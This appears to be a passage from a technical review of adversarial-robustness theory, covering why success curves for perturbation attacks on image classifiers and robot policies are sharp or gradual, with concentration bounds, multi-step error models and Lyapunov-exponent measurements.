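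### Why a neighbourhood can fill the space

The theorems that hold for every classifier rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the volume lies very close to any set that takes up a reasonable share of the space.

This is easiest to see on a sphere. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, the points in the northern hemisphere or within a distance of 0.1 of it make up 55% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 1,000 dimensions, they make up more than 99.5%. The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1, so with 1,000 coordinates, each is typically about 0.03 in size. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly the whole surface lies within 0.1 of the equator. The isoperimetric inequality extends this to other shapes. Expanding any set that covers at least half of the sphere by a given distance produces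 a set at least as large as expanding a hemisphere by the same distance.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, turn this into a statement about classifiers. Pick a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the sphere. The other labels cover at least half, so the points within ε of them cover almost everything. Only the few remaining points are safe from an attack with budget ε. The class can place many of its examples on those safe points only if it is very dense there. With V as the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the sphere, a random example is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε with probability at least

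$$1 - V \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2} .$$

For images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the natural space is a cube. The corresponding bound for straight-line distance, with a misprint in the exponent corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, is

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi \epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

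where U is the class's highest density in the cube. If the class fills the cube evenly, U is 1, and at least 99.3% of its examples lie within a distance of 1 of an error or are errors already. That holds for any number of pixels. In an image with 150,528 values, a distance of 1 amounts to only 0.66/255 per value if the attacker spreads it evenly.

The attacker may not be able to spread the change evenly across pixels, which makes the result weak for L-infinity budgets. For example, a classifier might label images by whether a single pixel is brighter than mid-grey. If images fill the cube evenly, attack success rises linearly and reaches 100% at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, however many other pixels there are. That budget is half of the brightness range, although 0.5 is a tiny straight-line distance in a cube whose diagonal is 388. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not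 very informative about L-infinity attacks on the cube. They note that it is nearly exact for some sets, so a cleverer proof would not help much.

They also looked for the predicted behaviour in trained networks. They enlarged MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. Without adversarial training, the networks for the larger images were much easier to fool. But the researchers proved that enlarging the images does not make the task itself harder to defend. The best achievable threshold, measured in straight-line distance, doubles each time the side length doubles, as does the length of the image vector. Networks with adversarial training followed this rule. Their curves doubled in width with each increase in side length, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, and all of them fell steeply, which the researchers describe as phase-transition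 behaviour.

These three curves are evidence against a phase transition by the strict definition. The threshold and the width both double, so their ratio stays the same as the images grow. Copying pixels adds dimensions but no independent noise to average out. The steepness of each curve may also come from adversarial training, as Risse and colleagues suggested for similar curves.

### Errors in noise and the nearest error

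How far an image is from its nearest error is hard to compute, but it is easy to measure how often a classifier fails when one adds random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect the two. If the errors around an image fill a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and the classifier fails on a share μ of copies with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the straight-line distance to the nearest error is

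$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original, about 24 times as far. Random noise must be this large to reach the boundary because almost all of it runs parallel to the boundary, while an attacker can move directly toward it. If the classifier weights all pixels equally, a distance of 0.23 corresponds to an L-infinity budget of about 1.1/255.

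Ford and colleagues tested the relation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images lay close to the prediction for a half-space. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. The prediction can also be far off for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, the distance predicted from noise was 0.246. A targeted attack found an error at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found a different wrong label at 0.024.

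According to the relation, images have similar minimal perturbations if they tolerate similar amounts of noise. The formula doesn't guarantee that they do, so it doesn't determine the shape of the success curve by itself.

The researchers also use a version of the isoperimetric inequality that needs no assumption about the boundary. For any classifier that fails on a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies, at least half of these copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The half-space is the most robust case possible, and even there the curve for the noisy copies rises gradually. With 1% errors, its width is again 1.1 times its threshold, in any number of dimensions.

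### Dohmatob's theorem and the MNIST curve

Dohmatob replaces the sphere and the cube with a condition on the data. Each class must satisfy a transportation-cost inequality with a noise level σ, which measures how tightly its probability concentrates. A normally distributed class qualifies if its standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. For a classifier with an error rate of err on that class, the critical budget is

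$$\epsilon_c = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\mathrm{err})},$$

and beyond it the accuracy under attack is at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\epsilon - \epsilon_c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With a 1% error rate, the critical budget is 3.0σ, and at twice that budget at most 1% of the class can still be classified correctly under attack. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises the critical budget to only 5.3σ.

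The theorem forces accuracy to be low at large budgets, but a jump also requires accuracy to stay high at smaller ones, and the theorem allows it to collapse at any of them. The theorem's ceiling on accuracy also does not fall especially steeply. At a 1% error rate, it reaches 10% only at a budget of 5.2σ. Since the budgets over which the ceiling falls are multiples of σ, adding dimensions does not sharpen the fall unless something else changes.

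Dohmatob derives a version for L-infinity budgets in which the critical budget is smaller by a factor of √d, so it would shrink towards zero for large images. This version does not hold for every classifier. The proof assumes that the L-infinity neighbourhood of a set contains the straight-line neighbourhood with √d times the radius, but the straight-line neighbourhood contains the L-infinity one. The single-pixel classifier is a counterexample, because the budget needed to fool it does not depend on d. The bound without the factor does hold for L-infinity. With pixel noise of σ = 0.5 and 1% errors, it gives a critical budget of 1.5, which is more than the whole brightness range.

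To accompany the theorem, Dohmatob trained a convolutional network to 98% accuracy on MNIST and attacked it at a series of L-infinity budgets. Accuracy declined slowly at first, then fell rapidly to chance level. Dohmatob interprets this as a phase transition consistent with the L-infinity result, but says more extensive experiments are needed to strengthen the case. The match is weak evidence because any bell-shaped distribution of minimal perturbations gives a curve that starts flat and then drops, and testing one network at one image size cannot show whether the drop gets narrower as images grow.

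### Attacks that change only a few values

Some attackers can change only a few input values, but by any amount. The budget is then k, the number of values they may change. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, study how well the best possible classifier can do against such an attacker when the data come from two normally distributed classes with independent noise. They scale the class averages so that the lowest possible error rate without an attack is 15.9% for any number of dimensions, d.

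An ordinary weighted sum is useless here because changing one value can shift it by any amount. The proposed classifier multiplies each value by its weight, discards the k largest and k smallest products, and adds up the rest. It also ignores some inputs where necessary. In one example, ignoring the most informative input, which is an especially good target for an attacker, raises the number of changes the classifier can withstand from roughly the cube root of d to roughly the square root of d.

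When all inputs are equally informative, the threshold is near √d. As d grows, the best error rate stays at 15.9% if k is well below √(d/ln d) and reaches 50%, or chance, if k is at least √d·ln d. Such a small number of changes is enough because each input has almost the same distribution in both classes. To erase the difference, the attacker only needs to overwrite a given input in about 0.8/√d of cases, which is about 0.8√d changes per example. For an image with 150,528 values, that is about 310 changes.

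The jump appears when one writes k as a power of d and plots error against the exponent. In terms of k itself, the proofs leave a wide gap. At d = 150,528, they guarantee a better-than-chance classifier only for attacks on one or two values, and they guarantee near-chance performance (an error rate of at least 41.6%) only for attacks on about 4,600 values or more. They don't show whether the error rate jumps or climbs steadily in between.

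Delgosha and colleagues also construct a case where the error rate does not jump even as a function of the exponent α in the budget k = d^α. They divide the inputs into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and give each block the same total information. The single input in the first block therefore carries as much information as the whole last block, which holds about half of all inputs. An attacker with k changes can wipe out the strongest blocks, which hold a share 2α of the information. For exponents up to one half, the best error rate is 1 − Φ(√(1 − 2α)). (The paper omits the square root, but its own definitions imply it.) This rate rises smoothly from 15.9% at α = 0 to 24% at α = 1/4 and 50% at α = 1/2.

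The two cases fit Perkins's rule of thumb that thresholds are sharp unless a few coordinates largely determine the outcome. They also suggest that the same network will have different curves for different tasks, depending on whether the useful evidence is spread evenly over the image or concentrated in a few places.

### How success scales with the attacker's share of the input

An attacker may also face a cap on the size of each change while having access to only part of the input. Godfrey and colleagues ran PGD on randomly chosen subsets of pixels, using a small network for MNIST, a larger one for CIFAR-10, and the standard ResNet50 for 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Under an L-infinity limit, attack success depended almost entirely on ε multiplied by the share of dimensions that the attacker could use. The curves for different shares nearly coincided when plotted against this product. For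 a limit on straight-line distance, ε had to be multiplied by the square root of the share instead.

The linear formula predicts both rules. If the attacker can change only a random tenth of the pixels, the sum of absolute weights over those pixels is about a tenth of the total, so the minimal perturbation is about ten times as large. A minimal perturbation of 2/255 with full access would become about 20/255. Restricting access multiplies the curve's threshold and width by the same factor, so a steep curve stays equally steep relative to its threshold. These results are for random subsets, and an attacker who chose the most influential pixels would need a smaller perturbation.

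Godfrey and colleagues compare their scaling rule with earlier theories. Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the cube does not depend on the number of usable dimensions when the budget is L-infinity or L2, which does not obviously fit the measurements. Godfrey and colleagues do not call this a contradiction, because the theory consists of inequalities that different approximations might change. Still, the other explanation, that networks behave almost linearly near each image, fits the measurements without adjustment.

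### Do the theorems predict the budgets seen on real images?

The bounds for the sphere and the cube become useless if a class occupies only a tiny part of the space, because its density there is then enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the size of that part for photographs of vegetable seeds and food and for AI-generated pictures. For each class, they measured the volume of a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. The volumes were about e^(−λn), where n is the number of values per image. Across the classes they list, λ was between 0.66 and 1.43 at 32 by 32 pixels and between 2.09 and 2.97 at 96 by 96. These estimates are rough because the researchers added flipped, cropped, filtered and compressed copies to have enough images for the calculation.

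With densities of this size, the corrected bound for the cube jumps from no information to near certainty. But even with the smallest λ, the jump occurs only at a root-mean-square change of about 0.46 per value, or 117/255. The attacks in the same study typically succeeded with a mean squared change between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, or a root-mean-square change of roughly 0.3/255 to 2.6/255. The theorem is correct, but its bound is uninformative at the budgets where real classifiers fail. The theorem also does not apply to a classifier that may decline to answer, although an attacker could then try to make it decline.

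The theorems also concern perturbations that exist, while an experiment reports only those that an attack found. They give an upper bound on the smallest successful perturbation, whereas certified radii give a lower bound. A weak search could miss the smallest perturbations and produce a measured threshold above the upper bound. On real images, however, attacks succeed at budgets far below the one at which the theorem would guarantee success, so something other than the unavoidable geometry of the cube must make these networks fragile.

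Even so, larger images were easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained four types of network on the same pictures at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, each without a defence and with each of three defences. For the most robust network at each size, they recorded the mean squared change at which attacks succeeded on 90% of the images. From the smallest size to the largest, it fell by a factor of about 6 for the food photographs (from 4.5/255 to 1.9/255 in root-mean-square terms) and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures (from 2.1/255 to 0.4/255). Targeted attacks needed somewhat larger changes than untargeted ones, and the difference shrank as the images grew.

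The whole curve moved towards smaller changes, at every success rate and not only at 90%. A phase transition in the strict sense would also require the curve to become narrower relative to its threshold, which the study did not measure. Its budgets are straight-line (L2) distances, so the results do not carry over directly to L-infinity. The researchers leave open whether larger images are more vulnerable because of how image classes lie in high-dimensional space or because of how networks process them. The enlarged MNIST digits show that the networks' processing can be enough. These larger images were no harder to defend in principle, but ordinary training still produced networks that were easier to fool.

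## Mathematical models of many decisions in a row

A robot under attack makes hundreds of decisions per episode, so the success curve depends both on how easily each decision goes wrong and on how the errors combine. The simplest models count corrupted steps and leave out any influence of one step on the next. Others track an error through the closed loop, where the policy's reactions can shrink or amplify it.

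### Counting corrupted steps

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and each step has its own minimal perturbation, drawn independently from the same distribution. The chance p that a budget ε corrupts a given step follows a logistic curve with a midpoint of 8/255 and a scale of 1/255:

$$p(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(255\epsilon - 8)}} .$$

For a single step, the transition width is 4.4/255. If the attack needs at least k corrupted steps out of 100, its chance of success is

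$$P_k(\epsilon) = \sum_{j=k}^{100} \binom{100}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{100-j} .$$

The formula reduces to p¹⁰⁰ when every step has to go wrong, as in an attack that must force a language model to produce an exact text, token by token. It becomes 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ when a single bad step is enough, as when a robot drops a glass.

| Corrupted steps needed | Budget for 50% success | Transition width | Width divided by midpoint |
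|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 8.0/255 | 4.4/255 | 0.55 |
| 1 of 100 | 3.0/255 | 3.1/255 | 1.02 |
| 10 of 100 | 5.8/255 | 0.9/255 | 0.15 |
| 50 of 100 | 8.0/255 | 0.5/255 | 0.06 |
| 100 of 100 | 13.0/255 | 3.1/255 | 0.24 |

If an episode fails only when every step fails, or when any one step fails, the rule mainly moves the threshold. If it fails when a fixed share of steps fail, the curve becomes much steeper. This is because the episode's threshold is the largest of the 100 step thresholds under the every-step rule, the smallest under the any-step rule, and roughly the middle one if half the steps must fail. A single unusual step can change the largest or smallest value a lot, but it barely affects the middle one.

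If the attack must corrupt a share q of T steps, and q is not close to 0 or 1, the transition width is about

$$\frac{2.56\, s}{\sqrt{T\, q\,(1-q)}},$$

where s is the scale of the single-step curve, here 1/255. With 10,000 steps instead of 100, the width for q = 1/2 falls from 0.5/255 to 0.05/255, while the midpoint stays at 8/255. This is a phase transition in the strict sense. Under the every-step rule, the same change raises the midpoint from 13.0/255 to 17.6/255 and leaves the width at 3.1/255. The ratio of width to threshold does fall, from 0.24 to 0.18, but only because the threshold creeps upwards.

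The figures for the two extreme rules depend on how common unusually weak or strong steps are. If the step thresholds follow a bell curve with the same single-step width, extreme steps are rarer than under the logistic curve, and both widths fall from 3.1/255 to 1.8/255. The logistic curve also gives each step a 0.03% chance of failing at a budget of zero. Over about 2,000 steps, half of all episodes would contain a failure without any attack, so the any-step calculation is unrealistic for very long episodes.

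Reliability engineers use the same mathematics for machines with many parts. *Reliability of Series and Parallel Systems with Correlated Nodes* (2016) describes k-out-of-n systems, which work as long as at least k of their n parts do. *Arbitrary threshold widths for monotone symmetric properties* adds a mixed design in which the parts form blocks and the system fails once every part in any one block fails. In that paper's example, the threshold's width shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, so adding parts sharpens the threshold very slowly. A robot that can absorb isolated errors but not an unbroken run of them would behave much like the block design. With 20 blocks of five steps, the midpoint stays at 8.0/255 and the width is 1.2/255, between the widths for the any-step and half-the-steps rules.

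### Steps that share a weakness

The sharpening disappears if all steps in an episode fail at the same budget. Corrupting one step, half of them or all 100 then requires the same budget, so every rule gives the single-step curve, with a midpoint of 8/255 and a width of 4.4/255. Full correlation is an extreme case, but successive camera images from one robot often look nearly the same, and the same lighting or awkward object position can affect a whole run.

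If the steps' thresholds are partly correlated, the width has a lower limit. Suppose each threshold is the sum of a part shared across the whole episode and a part specific to that step. Adding steps averages out only the second part. If the shared part accounts for a quarter of the variance and has the same kind of distribution, the width under the half-the-steps rule cannot fall below about 2.2/255, half the single-step width. Even if the shared part accounts for only 1% of the variance, the width stays above 0.4/255. Correlated pixels limit the sharpness of a linear image classifier's curve in the same way.

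Correlation also changes which goals are easy. At 8/255, if steps are independent, an any-step attack almost always succeeds and an every-step attack almost never does. If steps are fully correlated, both succeed half the time. The average number of corrupted steps is 50 in either case, so if correlation makes one goal easier, it must make another harder. *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark* (2026) gives a general version of this result, in which dependence raises reliability for some values of k and lowers it for others.

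Steps may also differ in importance. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. In open terrain it can recover from badly corrupted observations, but on the bridge the same corruption makes crossing nearly impossible. If the outcome depends only on one such step, the success curve for the whole episode is the same as the curve for that step, however many harmless steps surround it.

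Counting steps also ignores the agent's ability to recover. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticise attacks that treat steps as independent, because an agent can often choose other actions that earn about the same reward in the long run. In their illustration, a four-wheeled robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. A perturbation spread evenly over all its sensor readings sometimes pushed it towards hazards, but it still reached the goal. When the same budget was concentrated on the readings for the area ahead, the robot ran into hazards and failed.

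### Errors that feed back

Let e be the robot's distance from its intended path. At each step, the policy multiplies the existing error by a factor a, and the attack adds up to b times the budget:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + b\,\epsilon, \qquad e_0 = 0 .$$

If a is below 1, the policy corrects part of its error at each step. If a is above 1, its reactions make the error worse. After T steps, the contributions add up to a geometric series,

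$$e_T = b\,\epsilon\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1}) = b\,\epsilon\,\frac{a^T - 1}{a - 1} .$$

The episode fails if this error reaches a tolerance D, so the critical budget is

$$\epsilon_c = \frac{D\,(a-1)}{b\,(a^T - 1)} .$$

For a = 1, where the formula would divide zero by zero, the series gives D/(bT). The critical budgets for b = D = 1 are as follows.

| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
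| 10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.063 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.00086 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0000073 |

With a = 0.9, the threshold settles near 0.1, because the policy eventually removes as much error per step as the attack adds. With a = 1.1, doubling the episode from 50 to 100 steps lowers the threshold by a factor of more than 100. (The same growth could in principle occur within a network that processes its own output repeatedly, which is why the depth tests on a recurrent robot policy, covered below, are relevant.)

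*A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (Nasir and Zenati, 2025) derives a similar limit for a single disturbance at the start of a run. If nearby paths separate at a rate of at most σ per step, the final error stays below D as long as the initial error is below D·e^(−σT). In the linear example with a = 1.1, an attacker who perturbs only the first of 50 steps needs a budget of 0.0094. That is 11 times the budget needed when perturbing all 50 steps, so most of the damage comes from the earliest steps. With a = 0.9, early errors fade and the last few steps matter most.

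Feedback of this kind does not by itself make the curve steeper relative to its threshold. The final error is proportional to the budget for every value of a, and the jump comes from the pass/fail rule. If D varies by 20% in either direction between episodes, the threshold does too, whatever the value of a. But a smaller threshold has a narrower transition in absolute terms. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a sweep that started at 1/255 (0.0039) would miss the whole transition in the two longer a = 1.1 examples.

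Differences in a have a much larger effect than differences in D, because the formula raises a to the power T. Among episodes with a between 1.08 and 1.12, thresholds differ by up to a factor of 1.2 after 10 steps, 4 after 50 and 25 after 100. The average curve over these episodes therefore rises more gradually, relative to its threshold, as the episodes get longer. Under the half-the-steps rule, by contrast, longer episodes make the curve sharper. For stable episodes with a between 0.88 and 0.92, the thresholds stay within a factor of 1.5 of one another, even in very long runs. If a varies independently from step to step instead of between whole episodes, the variations partly cancel, and the spread in thresholds grows more slowly with T.

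### When a policy leaves familiar ground

Many robot policies learn by imitating recordings of an expert doing the task. Such a policy has learned what to do in the situations the expert encountered, so one mistake can put it in a situation it wasn't trained for. This problem is called compounding error, and its well-developed theory concerns mistakes from imperfect learning, but an attacker can cause the same kind of mistake deliberately.

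*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell that a policy which errs with probability η in situations the expert encounters may make up to T²η mistakes on average in a run of T steps. The bound grows with the square of T because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can cause mistakes at all the steps after it. If every step after the first mistake also goes wrong, the expected number of mistakes is roughly η(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or about half the bound when η is small. For T = 100 and η = 0.0001, that is about 0.5 mistakes per run, compared with 0.01 if mistakes had no after-effects.

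The bound improves to uTη under two conditions. The error rate η must hold in the situations that the policy itself reaches, not only in those the expert encounters, and a wrong action followed by expert behaviour must add at most u to the total cost. When the expert can recover from errors within a few steps, u is small and the damage grows only in proportion to T. When recovery is impossible, an attack follows the any-step rule, because the first successful corruption decides the episode. This kind of compounding lowers the threshold but barely steepens the curve.

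Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car that learns to drive from human recordings. In the recordings, a driver who is braking usually continues to brake, so the car learns to rely on its previous action. If it once brakes by mistake, it continues braking, and its own error becomes the evidence for the next one. Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty:

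- In the easy case, the policy can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and enough data removes the error.
- In the intermediate case, it cannot, but the expert visits every relevant situation at least occasionally, so the recordings contain examples of recovery.
- In the hard case, the policy can reach situations that the expert never visited, and it may have no way back.

They also found that simple imitation did very well on the standard benchmarks of the time, which they classified as easy cases. So a policy trained by imitation does not always suffer from compounding error.

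Leaving familiar ground can produce a real jump, which a small extension of the feedback model makes visible. Suppose the policy removes a tenth of its error per step as long as it stays within 0.5 of the intended path. Beyond that distance, the excess over 0.5 grows by a tenth per step. In symbols, with b = 1,

$$e_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0.9\,e_t + \epsilon & \text{if } e_t \le 0.5, \\ 0.45 + 1.1\,(e_t - 0.5) + \epsilon & \text{if } e_t > 0.5 . \end{cases}$$

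Inside the familiar region, the error settles at 10ε. With a budget of 0.049, it levels off at 0.49 and stays there. With a budget of 0.051, it would settle at 0.51, but it crosses the boundary after 38 steps and reaches 4.4 by step 100. A 4% larger budget therefore makes the error at step 100 nine times as large, and the gap keeps growing in longer episodes.

This threshold hardly depends on the definition of failure. Increasing the tolerance D from 1 to 10 raises the critical budget in a 100-step episode only from 0.0503 to 0.0516, whereas in the linear model the budget would rise tenfold. Repeating the analysis with several values of D would therefore distinguish the two models. The curve for many episodes would be steep only if the episodes had similar safe regions and correction factors. If the correction factor varied from 0.88 to 0.92, for instance, the thresholds in long episodes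 would range from about 0.04 to 0.06.

### Exponential error in stable systems

The quadratic bound applies when a policy picks from a fixed list of actions and can match the expert exactly most of the time. A robot arm's movements are continuous, so a learned policy is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially, even in systems that seem easy to control.

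They assume a strong form of stability, in which the effect of any disturbance dies away at a fixed rate. For two runs with states x and x′ and inputs u and u′, it requires

$$\|x_{t+1} - x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\,\|x_1 - x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\,\|u_k - u'_k\|, \qquad \rho < 1 .$$

If a policy and its environment together satisfy this condition, an attack that changes each action by at most Lε cannot push the state further than CLε/(1 − ρ) from its undisturbed path, however long the attack lasts. A budget below D(1 − ρ)/(CL) therefore cannot cause a failure. With C = L = D = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this limit is 0.1, the value at which the threshold settled in the simple model.

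In the theorem, the environment is stable by itself and also under the expert's control, but it need not be stable under the imitator's. The proof uses pairs of environments with matching experts. Each expert stabilises its own environment but not the other one, and the recordings do not reveal which of the two the learner faces. Copying the expert well therefore risks making the system unstable. For some task in this family, the error in use is at least proportional to

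$$\min\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\; \text{a fixed ceiling}\},$$

where H is the number of steps and εₙ measures the achievable error on the expert's own data. (It is unrelated to the attack budget.) The multiplier 1.05^H is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The ceiling depends on how smooth the policy is and how strongly it reacts to changes in its input.

This is a worst-case result for smooth policies that look only at the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state, so it does not predict how a particular robot will behave. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that imitation avoids the problem when the expert's recordings are varied enough. In simulations of one of their hard systems, a standard network accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy (which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random values) did better, and executing several actions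 at a time improved it further. However, if the environment is unstable without control, no method that learns only from expert recordings avoids exponential error growth in every case.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain why executing several actions at a time, called action chunking, helps. While the robot carries out a chunk, its actions do not respond to its latest errors, so a stable environment has time to damp them. In environments that are not stable by themselves, adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording gives the policy examples of how to recover. Both techniques reduce the growth factor a, so they should also raise the attack threshold in long episodes. However, the theorems do not cover attacks, and a corrupted observation at the start of a chunk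 may spoil the whole chunk.

### Measuring error growth in trained policies

The growth factor a has a standard counterpart for complicated systems, the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ. It measures the average exponential rate at which two almost identical states separate:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t \to \infty}\; \lim_{\|\delta_0\| \to 0} \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{\|\delta_t\|}{\|\delta_0\|},$$

where δ₀ is the initial difference and δₜ the difference after t steps. In the linear model, λ is simply ln a, so a = 1.1 corresponds to λ = 0.095. A negative exponent means that nearby runs converge. In a chaotic system the exponent is positive, but the runs remain within a bounded region, so the differences grow exponentially until they are about as large as the region itself.

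Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for policies that learned by trial and error on seven simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Three tasks were simple, with four state variables each: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. The other four had 18 state variables each and involved legged robots: making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a "cheetah" run. The researchers trained three policies per task with each of three algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3. For comparison, they included a controller that did nothing.

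To estimate the exponents, they shifted the state by 0.0001 in each direction and followed the differences for 1,000 steps from 20 starting states, rescaling the differences every ten steps to keep them small. They also summed the exponents over all directions. If the largest exponent is positive and the sum is negative, this indicates chaos, because differences grow in at least one direction while the overall volume of possible states shrinks.

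Without control, the exponents were zero in every task. The three simple tasks were stable under SAC and TD3 but mildly chaotic under Dreamer V3. All three algorithms produced chaos in the four complex tasks, although the policies earned high rewards. In one example, SAC controlled the walker from starting positions that differed only in torso angle, by up to 0.0005 degrees either way. The runs diverged clearly after about 50 steps and ended with very different total rewards. When Young and Pugeault varied the size of an initial disturbance in a fixed direction, the total reward oscillated rapidly between high and low values. They call this a fractal return surface.

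They then changed Dreamer V3 to discourage chaos. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and uses it to simulate future runs. Because the model is partly random, repeated predictions from the same state differ. The new version simulates three futures and adds the variance between them to the training loss, so the policy learns to choose actions whose consequences stay close together.

| Task | Exponent, standard | Exponent, modified | Reward, standard | Reward, modified |
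|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Pole balancing | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Pole swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, standing | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walking | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, running | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

For the standard walker policies, the exponents imply that small errors grow by 14% to 18% per step, or tenfold about every 14 to 17 steps. The modification lowered the exponent in six of the seven tasks, but only the point mass became stable.

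Young and Pugeault also added random noise to every observation in six of the tasks. The modified policies earned more reward than the standard ones in four tasks and about the same in two. These results do not match the changes in the exponents well. The exponent fell most for standing, which showed no clear gain under noise, and rose for pole swing-up, which did improve. The exponent describes tiny disturbances, whereas the noise had a standard deviation of up to 1. The study did not include a gradient-based attack such as PGD, so it shows that these systems amplify small errors but does not measure an attack threshold.

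A follow-up paper, *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), traces much of the chaos to the reward. The reward for walking specifies the height, angle and speed of the torso, so the other variables can drift. GIFT selects the best of 128 runs and trains the policy further to stay close to that run in all observed variables. For SAC on six walker and humanoid tasks, this lowered the exponents by factors of 8 to 56 without much loss of reward. For the humanoid's walk, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.003 while the reward rose from 920 to 940.

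Young and Pugeault describe the improvement as roughly tenfold for both SAC and PPO, another training algorithm, but in their measurements PPO's exponents fell by a factor of about three at most, and on one task the exponent rose. PPO also had low exponents on all three humanoid tasks, where it earned fewer than 100 of a possible 1,000 points, so a policy that consistently fails can still have a low exponent.

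### What chaos does to the success curve

Chaos makes a run hard to predict but does not necessarily make it fail. After a small disturbance, two walkers may be at different points in their stride while both still walk well. An attack on such a system succeeds only if the disturbance can lead to failure.

If it does, there may be no practically safe budget. The critical disturbance shrinks roughly as e^(−λT), as in Nasir and Zenati's bound. With λ = 0.16, a difference the size of the rounding error in double-precision arithmetic (about 10⁻¹⁶) grows to order 1 in about 230 steps. Errors grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, in each Lyapunov time, 1/λ, so a more precise measurement extends the prediction by only a few Lyapunov times. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the Lyapunov time more loosely, as the horizon beyond which predictions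 become effectively meaningless.

For some other attacks on learning agents, a safe budget provably exists. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who alters the rewards during training to make an agent learn a harmful policy. They prove that the attack is impossible if the largest change to any reward stays below one limit, and feasible above a second, higher limit. The threshold lies between the two limits, but they do not show how steeply success rises there.

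Chaos can also make the outcome rise and fall as a particular disturbance grows, as the walker's reward did. A disturbance of 0.0002 might topple the robot while one of 0.0003 in the same direction leaves it standing. With a budget of 0.0003, an ideal attacker could still use the smaller disturbance, but FGSM always moves values by the full budget, so it may alternate between success and failure several times on a single episode as the budget grows.

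Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, supply the theory behind the fractal returns. They consider runs without a time limit, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, with γ below 1. If errors grow faster than this weighting shrinks, that is, if λ > −ln γ, their bound on the change in total reward is proportional only to

$$\|\delta_0\|^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln \gamma}{\lambda} .$$

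With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, α is about 0.1, so halving the bound takes a disturbance roughly 1,000 times smaller. Their example shows that the exponent α cannot be improved in general. The state starts at zero and would stay there if undisturbed, but the policy multiplies any deviation by θ > 1 at each step until it reaches a limit of 1. Each tenfold reduction in the initial error delays this by only a fixed number of steps. The system is unstable but not chaotic, so a positive λ alone does not prove chaos. Wang and colleagues also point out that total reward is smooth when the run has a fixed length and the dynamics are smooth. But for a 1,000-step walker episode with λ = 0.16, the smoothness might appear only for disturbances of around 10⁻⁷⁰, far too small to matter in any experiment.

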